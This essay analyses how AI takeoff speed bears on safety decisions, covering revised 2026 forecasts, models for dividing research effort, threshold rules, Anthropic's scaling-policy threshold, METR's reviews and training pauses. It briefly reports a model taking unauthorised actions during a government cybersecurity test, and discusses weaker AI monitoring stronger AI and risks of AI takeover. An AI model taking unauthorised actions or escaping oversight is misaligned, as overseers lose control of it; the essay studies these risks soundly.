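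Most of the simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also took their existing model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date among these was February 2027, but even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached that speed-up. The February date therefore came from a small set of runs with unusual assumptions, in a model that had just made a bad prediction. The forecast became later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. They looked for the cause of the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

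Christiano changed his forecast in the same month. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Patel had earlier summarised Christiano's timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. By November 2026, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. The two forecasts may not refer to exactly the same milestone, but the change is very large either way. The main reasons he gave were AI's recent performance in mathematics and computer science research, and the reports from METR and Anthropic.

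In a series of lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he also said there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years, but he acknowledged that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases could supply a probability, so any figure was someone's subjective opinion.

If superintelligence arrived within a year and the economy then doubled in a year, takeoff would be fast by the test Christiano proposed in 2018, because world output would not have doubled over four years first. In 2022 he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, and his new forecast makes it a good deal more plausible.

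### Responsiveness or earlier overconfidence

A forecaster whose probabilities are perfectly reliable will still occasionally make a large revision, so a large revision does not by itself show overconfidence. Suppose such a forecaster first gives many events a 4% chance each. About 4% of them will happen. Of those whose probability later rises to 50%, half will happen, so at most about 8% of the events can reach that level. Jumps much more frequent than that would show that the original probabilities were too extreme.

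Several people misjudged the speed-up in 2026, including Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project and some of METR's own staff. A single surprise affected all of them, so it would be wrong to count their errors as several independent failures or their new forecasts as several independent confirmations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this is a small circle, in which Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Christiano. The forecasters also drew heavily on the same METR report, from which Anthropic had removed the most important evidence.

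The AI Futures Project's reaction suggests that its members never fully believed the 4% their model gave. To raise a claim from 4% to even odds, evidence has to be 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. METR's estimate was probably not that strong, because it had a wide range and few readers could check it. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence too, but they called METR's report the single biggest influence. If they were right to accept a speed-up of 1.7 so readily, they must already have thought there was a fair chance that the model was badly wrong. That was sensible, but it means that people who relied on the published 4% were using a figure that was too low.

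Some of the evidence was also available earlier. About six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Christiano said that even a year before, AI had been moving much faster than he had expected. In *AI #194*, Zvi argued that people did "too much updating" in November, partly to make up for having updated too little before. That seems right. The forecasters did respond to evidence, but they would have done better to change their views gradually over the previous year, and their earlier ranges were too narrow.

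If 2027 passes without superintelligence, that won't discredit a forecast of one in three, because events given that chance should fail to happen two times out of three. Suppose a reader starts out trusting Christiano, who gives superintelligence a 33% chance of arriving within the year, as much as a sceptic who gives it 1%. If it doesn't arrive, the reader should favour the sceptic by about three to two, because the sceptic gave that outcome 99% and Christiano gave it 67%. If it does arrive, the reader should favour Christiano by about 33 to one. Both Christiano and the AI Futures Project were forecasting what would happen without a deliberate slowdown, so if companies pause in the meantime, a year without superintelligence won't count against either of them.

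## Which choices depend on takeoff speed

The forecasts of November 2026 gave many people reason to reconsider takeoff speed, but not every plan should have changed as a result. A plan depends on speed if we would choose differently knowing that takeoff will last five weeks than knowing that it will last five years. A company that would protect its models from theft in both cases can pay for the security without waiting for a better forecast. A government that intends to pass laws as problems appear does depend on speed, because its approach is workable over five years but would leave it with almost no plan for a five-week takeoff.

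### Who will do the safety research

Takeoff speed affects the choice of research topic mainly by changing who else will work on the problem. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Shlegeris compares research under fast takeoff to research in a normal field, where people try to solve a technical problem because they want it solved. Under slow takeoff, he thinks today's safety researchers are in an odd collaboration with a much larger number of later AI developers, who will want their systems to behave but may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. Researchers then have to predict what those developers will find obvious.

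He had got this prediction wrong himself. He used to think that only people obsessed with alignment would have come up with several well-known methods, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He came to think that developers would use simple versions of these methods anyway, because anyone with a good question-answering system would naturally use it to help check the next one. On this view, the inventors mostly contributed by working out how far the methods could go.

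Shlegeris defines slow takeoff by whether AI is already very important before AGI arrives, so his argument is about the run-up to AGI. Much of that run-up has now happened. Chappell's critic pointed out that AI companies, universities and some governments already work on safety. They will continue even if the last stage takes only months. Whatever speed they expect from here, people choosing a project today should therefore ask what those groups will leave undone.

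Some research has to start early, no matter how many people join later. If a problem takes ten years of steps that must be done in order, a thousand researchers who join at the start of a five-year takeoff won't solve it in time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that sequential work has some advantage but expect the quantity of later work to outweigh it. Their view is plausible for experiments that many teams can run in parallel, but much less so for a long chain of theoretical work, where the case for starting now is strong whether takeoff is fast or slow.

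### Dividing effort between two scenarios

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised researchers to aim technical work at fast takeoff because few others would have time to help in that case. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, set out a formula for this kind of reasoning, although he applied it to whether AI arrives soon or late. If nobody knows whether a problem needs ten units of work or a hundred thousand, each doubling of the total adds roughly the same chance of solving it. Going from 100 units to 200 then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra unit is worth about ten times as much when the total is 100. Hence

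value of one more unit ∝ probability of the scenario / total work done in it

Suppose the chance of fast takeoff is 20%, and people will do 100 units of work in total if takeoff is fast and 1,000 if it is slow. A unit aimed at fast takeoff is worth 0.20/100, or 0.0020, and a unit aimed at slow takeoff is worth 0.80/1,000, or 0.0008. The unit aimed at fast takeoff is worth 2.5 times as much, even though slow takeoff is four times as likely. The two units are worth the same when the chance of fast takeoff is about 9%, as in the earlier example of tenfold leverage. If work for the fast case is only half as likely to succeed, perhaps because there would be no time to correct mistakes, the break-even point rises to 17%.

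This calculation assumes that each unit helps in only one scenario, that success is equally valuable in both, and that the extra work changes neither the takeoff speed nor how much other people do. It also assumes one particular rate of diminishing returns. Changing a single assumption can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Break-even chance of fast takeoff | Value of a unit aimed at fast takeoff, relative to slow, at a 20% chance |
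|---|---|---|
| As above | 9% | 2.5 |
| Work for the fast case is half as likely to succeed | 17% | 1.25 |
| Slow takeoff brings 30 times as much total work | 3% | 7.5 |
| Slow takeoff brings 1.4 times as much total work | 42% | 0.35 |
| Chance of success rises with the square root of total work | 24% | 0.79 |

The figures of 1.4 and 30 are the lowest and highest of five estimates that Cotton-Barratt collected from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The researchers estimated how much more work people would do if AI came late than if it came soon, so their numbers don't transfer directly to takeoff speed. But the range suggests that well-informed people can disagree about the amount of other work by a factor of twenty, enough to move the break-even point from 3% to 42%. Cotton-Barratt also warned that his assumption about returns could substantially affect his conclusions.

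A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay asked whether their advice depended on how hard alignment is. If 100 units of work would not come close to solving the problem, one more achieves nothing. The reply was that nobody has robust arguments about the difficulty, so people should allow for a wide range of possibilities and make only a modest adjustment. That is reasonable, but it means the argument for fast takeoff depends partly on uncertainty about how hard alignment is, and would weaken if researchers learned that it was very hard.

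The advantage also shrinks as people act on it. In the main example, once researchers have put another 150 units of work into fast takeoff, bringing its total to 250, a unit is worth 0.0008 in either scenario. Total work is then split 20 to 80, matching the probabilities. So on these assumptions, the field should favour work on fast takeoff now only because other people will supply most of the work for slow takeoff later.

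Cotton-Barratt built a second model in which work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to everything done so far leaves the total 1% higher from then on. The value of extra work in this model depends on how much people have already done, not on how much they will do eventually. With the median estimates, work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI in the first model, but in the second, work on later AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. The same contrast probably applies to takeoff speed, so a researcher who trains students and builds up a field has less reason to focus on fast-takeoff scenarios than one who works alone on a technical problem.

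### Decisions that can change the speed

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the opposite advice about strategy. They thought it was a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a direction for the field, because that choice may affect whether takeoff is fast. They also thought people should generally push for a slow takeoff, partly because safety researchers would then see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable.

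Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 40% if takeoff is fast and 70% if it is slow, and the chance of fast takeoff is 20%. A research project that raises the 40% to 45% improves the overall chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. A policy that lowers the chance of fast takeoff from 20% to 15% improves it by 1.5 points. Someone who assumes that takeoff will be fast would wrongly choose the research, because under that assumption the research adds five points and the policy adds none.

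Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example was neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Such a system would probably be hard to understand and control, which is a good reason to avoid it if takeoff will be fast. But a system that is hard to understand may also be less able to improve itself, so building AI this way might make a fast takeoff less likely. They concluded that people should perhaps prefer it. Few people would choose that design today, but the same argument applies to any choice between a more transparent system and one that is worse at AI research.

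They also worried that public warnings about recursive self-improvement might encourage some people to try it, and so bring about the fast takeoff that the warnings were meant to prevent. A safety researcher can reasonably work on the assumption of fast takeoff in private and still avoid presenting self-improvement as the natural way to build advanced AI.

All this depends on slow takeoff being better, which is likely but not certain. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that the years before superintelligence may carry an unusually high annual risk of engineered pandemics or war between great powers. Its argument is about when AI arrives, but a long takeoff could also prolong this dangerous period. If each extra year brought a 2% risk of such a catastrophe, the total risk over ten extra years would be about 18%, enough to cancel more than half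 of the 30-point advantage in the example.

### Institutions and early warnings

A plan that relies on institutions reacting during takeoff depends heavily on takeoff speed. If an agency needs six months to investigate an incident and issue a rule, it can do so six times in a three-year takeoff but can't finish once in a three-month one. Powers that a legislature grants in advance, such as ordering an immediate inspection, are useful at either speed. So takeoff speed affects how an institution should work more than whether to build it.

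Forethought expects institutions to respond better in a slow takeoff because they would have more warning and could use AI that people still control to help find solutions. It thinks this would help most with problems that almost everyone wants solved, such as pandemics, and less with problems such as the corruption of human values. A slow takeoff may therefore not solve every problem by default, since people may waste the extra time if they don't agree that a problem exists.

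Another common plan is to learn from smaller failures. In a 2020 online exchange with Shah, Kokotajlo summarised the argument that companies and politicians may ignore a theoretical argument, and even a demonstration, but will listen once AI has caused millions of dollars in damage. On this view, takeoff will be slow enough for that to happen before it is too late. He found this coherent but doubted several steps. A system quietly seeking influence might not fail visibly. Competitors might accept the losses because they expected larger profits. Developers might apply a superficial fix, or decide that the AI had failed because it wasn't clever enough and try to make it cleverer.

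A slower takeoff does little to resolve most of these doubts. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a smaller failure exposes the problem, and a 50% chance that developers then find the real cause. Even with unlimited time, warnings would lead to a proper solution in only 30% of cases. Slow progress also has its own danger, since developers may take many small steps without stopping to consider any of them, while a single enormous step would at least get their attention. Shah thought useful warnings could also come after AI had begun to speed things up, because people would have adapted to the pace by then.

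Some safety methods use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Forethought expects these methods to work less well if capabilities rise rapidly. Their success probably depends most on how much stronger each system is than the one monitoring it. A developer that improves its AI slightly every week may be safer in this respect than one that improves it hugely every two years, even though the first developer's takeoff would be faster in calendar time.

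### Releasing a new model

In the same exchange, Kokotajlo came up with the hypothetical company that releases an enormous new model because it thinks discontinuities are unlikely. He wanted to test whether a belief about takeoff could affect an important decision. He told Shah that if the scenario seemed plausible, the widespread belief in slow takeoff worried him even more. Shah replied that the scenario sounded quite likely.

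Shah's reasoning was more limited than the company's. If earlier tenfold increases in scale had made only a moderate difference to general ability, he thought it extremely unlikely that the next one would produce a system able to take over the world. He would not have used the same argument to show that the model wasn't deceptive. He did start from the view that progress is continuous, that warnings will therefore come first, and that MIRI is probably wrong about a danger nobody has yet seen in a weaker form. But he would also have considered MIRI's specific arguments.

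Kokotajlo and Shah disagreed partly because they assumed different jumps in model size. Kokotajlo had in mind a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's largest at the time. Shah assumed that the company building the new model had already built one a tenth of its size. His argument is much stronger under that assumption, because a company that grows its models tenfold at a time can compare each one with a recent predecessor, while a company that skips several steps has to extrapolate a long way, just when a trend would be most useful.

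The decision therefore depends on whether this model jumps ahead of the trend, and hardly at all on how long takeoff will last. Even someone who is confident that progress is gradual may have good reason to wait. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as another month of testing. The company is 99% sure that the model continues the trend, and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten if it doesn't. The expected loss from releasing the model is then 10 times the cost of the tests, so they are worth running if they would prevent more than a tenth of such catastrophes. Shah said that he would mainly be thinking about how cautious to be when the worst outcome is so bad.

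### Careers and money

For many careers, the date when takeoff starts matters more than how long it lasts. In his essay for Forethought, Ord lists completing a PhD, founding a research field and rising through a large organisation among the projects that bring benefits only after some years. A student who begins a five-year PhD now needs takeoff to start no earlier than about 2032. If takeoff starts sooner, whether it lasts a month or a year makes little difference to the value of the PhD.

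Speed matters more to someone whose work would be useful during takeoff. An official who is good at negotiating between governments may have a great deal to do in a takeoff that lasts five years, and almost nothing in one that lasts five weeks. If takeoff is that short, the official can help most by getting agreements signed beforehand.

Forethought argues that researchers and donors should give different weight to early and late automation of AI research. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and expects takeoff to be slower the later automation comes. Researchers and policy experts who can start immediately may have the most influence over AI takeover if automation comes early. Donors may have more influence if it comes later, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety within a year or two. In a slower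 takeoff, donors might also be able to use large numbers of AI systems that do research about as well as humans, without finding and training people.

Forethought calls this a rough research note. It relies on some debatable estimates, such as the future being 30 to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, provided AI doesn't take over. But the point about money seems right. Suppose a pound saved for a slow takeoff does three times as much good as a pound spent today, and a pound saved for a fast one does none because there is no time to spend it. Saving is better if the chance of slow takeoff is above one in three. A researcher and a donor who both put fast takeoff at 30% could therefore plan for different scenarios without either making a mistake.

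In November 2026 Zvi proposed a useful check for any plan. He thought superintelligence in 2027 was a real possibility, so a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

### When better evidence is worth buying

Better evidence about takeoff speed is useful to a decision-maker only if it could change the decision. Suppose a funder thinks fast takeoff has a 20% chance, and the break-even point is the original 9%. If a study could move the funder's estimate only to 15% or 25%, the funder would aim research at fast takeoff either way, so the study wouldn't help with this choice.

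Suppose a more powerful study is equally likely to move the estimate to 5% or to 35%. At 5%, a unit aimed at slow takeoff is worth 0.00095, nearly twice as much as one aimed at fast takeoff, so the funder would switch. At 35%, a unit aimed at fast takeoff is worth 0.0035. The average value of a unit is then about 0.0022, compared with 0.0020 without the study, so the study is worth up to about a tenth of the budget. The gain is fairly small because the funder's first choice was right half the time, and because a mistake near the break-even point loses little value.

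The same study could be much more useful to someone facing a different choice. In the invented example from earlier, a long halt was justified only if the chance of fast takeoff was above 40%. If a government deciding on a halt put the chance at 35%, evidence that might raise its estimate to 50% could change its decision. A research funder with the same estimate could ignore that evidence, because it would make the same choice at either figure.

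Sometimes other facts are easier to find out than takeoff speed. Cotton-Barratt thought it could be valuable to improve the estimates in his models, since people had paid little attention to most of them and different people's figures could favour either early or later AI. A funder who doesn't know whether slow takeoff would bring 1.4 or 30 times as much safety work could learn something by surveying what companies and governments are already doing. The survey could easily affect the funder's decision more than another year of argument about takeoff speed.

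### Whether speed matters much at all

The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, argued in November 2026 that people should spend less time debating whether there will be an intelligence explosion. He thinks that even at its present pace, AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. In about three years it has gone from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counts that as an explosion. In September, when he introduced Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happened in 2027.

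Smith also doubts that people could do much about an intelligence explosion if one is possible. Halving the pace of AI progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, which he considers a minor delay. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. Once the explosion began, he thinks, alignment research would immediately fall behind.

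He is right that many choices are the same at either speed, and that steady progress can be dangerous too. But speed affects what people can do in the period before AI becomes godlike. A six-month lead gives a company only a modest advantage if AI improves evenly until 2040, but it could be decisive, as Cotra argues, if most of the improvement happens in a few months of 2027.

Smith accepts that slowing down might let alignment research catch up if progress is steady, but denies that it would help in an explosion. By his own argument, then, anyone deciding whether to support a slowdown needs some idea of which is more likely. Even before an explosion, a two-year delay may be worth more than he suggests. If safety researchers need four more years and an explosion would otherwise come in two, halving the pace of AI development gives them just enough time to finish.

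Smith could reply that people should plan for steady progress because they can still make a difference in that scenario. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reason in the same way but reach the opposite conclusion about technical work, because they think early work makes far more difference in a fast takeoff. If it makes no difference there, even a 90% chance of fast takeoff would not justify aiming at it. The disagreement is about whether safety methods and emergency plans prepared in advance would still work once a fast takeoff had begun, and measuring how fast AI is improving won't resolve it.

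## What should trigger a commitment: observed acceleration or expected acceleration

A safety method or an emergency plan helps only if someone uses it early enough, so companies and governments need a rule for when to start. Under a forecast rule, they act as soon as they think a fast takeoff is likely enough. Under a threshold rule, they wait until a measured quantity, such as how much AI speeds up research, passes a level they chose in advance. Under a staged rule, they start now with reversible steps that require few resources and leave the resource-intensive ones for later.

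The table compares these rules by their average gain, using the hypothetical halt from earlier, which causes a loss of 40 but prevents a loss of 100 if takeoff is fast. Company reports raise an alarm in 80% of fast cases and 10% of the others. The table gives results for a government that puts the probability of fast takeoff at 15% and for one that puts it at 60%.

| Rule | Gain at 15% | Gain at 60% |
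|---|---|---|
| Forecast: halt now | −25 | 20 |
| Threshold: halt after an alarm that comes in time | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| Threshold: halt after an alarm so late that half the loss has happened | −2.2 | 3.2 |
| Staged: spend 1 now so that a halt can follow an alarm at once | 2.8 | 26.2 |

The forecast rule never acts too late, but with a 15% forecast it halts unnecessarily 85% of the time. The threshold rule halts unnecessarily in only 8.5% of cases. If its alarms come late, though, the first government would do better to ignore them, and the second would do better to halt now. The staged rule risks very little on a false alarm, and it works well here because one unit of preparation is enough to make the response quick.

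In practice, preparation may take much longer. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticised Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for proposing transparency rules first and binding rules later while predicting powerful AI within one or two years. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. If binding rules took as long, they would arrive after the powerful AI he predicts.

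That objection is strong against a first stage that only collects information, but weaker if the first stage also settles what will happen after an alarm. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one such scheme, which Amodei suggested in September 2026. Once a model reached a defined level of ability, its developer would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before going further.

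### OpenAI's bet on a slow takeoff

OpenAI adopted a strategy based on takeoff speed before anyone could measure that speed. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Two people outside the company reconstructed the reasoning in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither was fully convinced by it.

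They granted that a slow takeoff that started late would be safer still. The argument for hurrying is that takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon. One reason is compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. If AI stalled for a decade while chips kept improving, a new method might exploit ten years of better hardware at once. Another reason is that only a handful of companies were at the frontier in 2023. All were Western and most took the risks seriously, so they might agree to go slowly more easily than a larger, more varied group would later.

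The argument also requires time during takeoff to be more valuable than time before it. During takeoff, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and governments could respond to effects they had seen. One commenter guessed that a month during takeoff is worth ten months beforehand for alignment research. At that rate, a company that brings takeoff forward by a year makes up for the lost time if takeoff lasts about five weeks longer as a result, but loses the full year if takeoff doesn't get any longer.

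Another commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can choose only whether to accelerate. The commenter then imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival across the two worlds is 25% with acceleration and 3% with restraint.

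On those figures, a company should accelerate unless it is about 98% sure of being in the first world. But the result depends almost entirely on the jump from 5% to 50%, which no data supports. If acceleration raised the chance only from 5% to 6%, the company should hold back whenever it thought the first world more likely than the second.

A third commenter expected governments to find the argument weak and to suspect motivated reasoning, since it recommended what OpenAI had commercial reasons to do anyway. This commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that hurrying slows takeoff, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The reconstruction offers only plausible mechanisms, and one of them has weakened since. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers only six or seven months behind, so an agreement among Western companies would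 now cover less of the frontier.

OpenAI's emphasis has changed too. In a 2026 statement that Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the company said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, which is closer to a threshold rule. Zvi adds that companies and governments must lay the groundwork for pacing beforehand, or they will be unable to coordinate when they need to.

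### Measuring something that doubles within months

A threshold works best when the quantity it measures changes little in the time people need to respond. Suppose a government wants controls in force before AI makes research five times as fast. It needs three months to measure the speed-up and nine more to act. The table shows how low it must set the threshold if the increase over the normal pace doubles at regular intervals.

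| Time for the excess to double | Speed-up at which the alarm must sound |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 3.8 times |
| 12 months | 3 times |
| 5 months | 1.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.25 times |

In the first row, the trigger is a level that nobody could mistake for ordinary progress. In the last row, it has to be a level that evaluators can barely detect, given that METR's range for Anthropic ran from 1.3 to 3. So if growth is fast, a government must either accept many false alarms or get the real warning too late.

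Some measures of automation have grown even faster than the last row assumes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% by August, so the share doubled more than four times in six months. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction, with a person overseeing it. Anthropic plans to publish risk reports every three to six months, so the share could have been far below a 10% threshold in one report and far above it in the next.

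The share can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. Anthropic also did the grading itself, and it acknowledges that the industry has no standard method. Even a threshold rule depends on a forecast, because a company can't set a sensible threshold without some view of how fast the measured quantity will grow.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that applies whether the company observes a large enough speed-up in its research or only expects one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up that research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

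Reaching it does not oblige Anthropic to stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the current policy dropped earlier unilateral commitments to slow or halt if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

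METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the evidence Anthropic gave in February 2026 that it was well short of automated research. Most of that evidence came from a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question, according to the review, was whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it even if they put the chance at 40%.

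The survey's wording also leaned towards a reassuring result. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

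METR found a larger gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because AI could not fully automate research, but AI might speed up progress enormously before it reaches that point. If AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the direction, research could already be moving dangerously fast.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It advised Anthropic to survey more people, include an answer option such as "below 1%", and track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficient its algorithms were becoming.

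By August, Anthropic was much closer to its threshold. In its public risk report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

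METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further after reading her colleagues' later assessment and said Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

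Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. If the uncertainty was similar to the range METR gave in October, the true figure was about as likely to be above 2 as below it. A better rule would state how sure the company has to be, for example by requiring stronger security once there is a 20% chance that the speed-up exceeds 2. The private August estimate would probably have triggered that requirement.

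On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. So Anthropic accepted the consequences of the threshold without saying its August statement had been wrong.

Counting expected acceleration makes sense for the measures this threshold calls for. Better protection against theft takes time to build and is useful at any takeoff speed, so a company loses little by starting early. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. A company that wanted to delay could say it expected slower progress, and only an evaluator with access to unreleased models could contradict it.

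### The steps of 30 November

Amodei called for a slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. On 30 November he announced what Anthropic would do about it, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the decision and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety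 and security work, with more than a hundred to follow, and that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median gain of only two to three days from the six-week delay to pretraining, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the gain. The gain is small because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue during the delay.

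The shorter wait could matter more because it would recur with every frontier model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, even on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All of Lifland's estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

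Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a cruder calculation. If AI escapes human control after six more generations, and all progress stops during a 14-day wait for each one, the total delay is 84 days. He called the offer hopelessly inadequate for a company that might destroy the world. Lifland's estimate is lower, which is plausible because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

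### How much evidence each step needs

Justifying the delay to pretraining takes very little evidence about takeoff speed. If the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it can't set Anthropic back much either. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though some of that rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the stock that day. Even to someone who thinks fast takeoff very unlikely, the delay is worthwhile if the security and alignment work is worthwhile.

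The 14-day wait would slow Anthropic down more. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every two months, it would do almost a quarter of its capabilities research without its best model. The wait would make little difference if AI hardly speeds up research. The more AI speeds it up, the more progress Anthropic would give up by waiting, and the more time the wait would gain. Since Anthropic can drop the rule whenever it likes, METR's finding of a doubling seems more than enough to justify trying it.

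A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days needs stronger evidence, because it would bind companies that disagree with the forecast and might reduce the American lead. A five-month delay would use up most of a lead of six or seven months if Chinese developers kept their pace. ChinaTalk thinks they probably wouldn't, because they learn from American models and methods and would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. It expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the lead but not eliminate it. If so, a false alarm would do less harm than many opponents of a slowdown assume.

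A general halt needs the most evidence. Even a perfect forecast of takeoff speed wouldn't resolve the disagreement between Amodei and people who want a halt, because they also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks people need many years to learn how to align superintelligence. If China refuses the international agreement that the AI Futures Project wants, he would have companies resume development after their pause, as slowly as they can without losing to China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small.

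Companies have also paused training in response to observed incidents. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in the summer of 2026. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. These pauses show that a company can respond far faster than a legislature when it has a clear reason. But the incidents were evidence about whether developers could control their models, and provided little evidence about how fast the next models would improve. A company that waits for incidents is also relying on the first serious one being survivable.

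### Companies as judges of their own thresholds

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed. It also decides which research counts as safety work, which exempts that research from the 14-day wait. The announcement came eleven days after the company's shares began trading, but Anthropic had told investors in October that it had postponed a training run by more than a month. Meanwhile, it released new products in September and November.

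The October filing also supports Anthropic's account. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that something really did change. Amodei can also point to choices that cost his company money. In Zvi's summary, these include holding back its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, although a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. These choices are some evidence that Anthropic will accept financial losses for the sake of caution, but they don't show that it will recognise the right moment to act.

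Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants licensed outside testers, evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and a government power to block training. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but says companies have not given them quite the access promised, in order to protect trade secrets.

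METR's reviews show both the value of outside reviewers and how much they depend on the company. For the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the entire review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. By the autumn Anthropic could only redact, and METR used its greater freedom to contradict the company about the threshold. But Anthropic still decided whether to give METR access, and METR could not make the company act on its findings.

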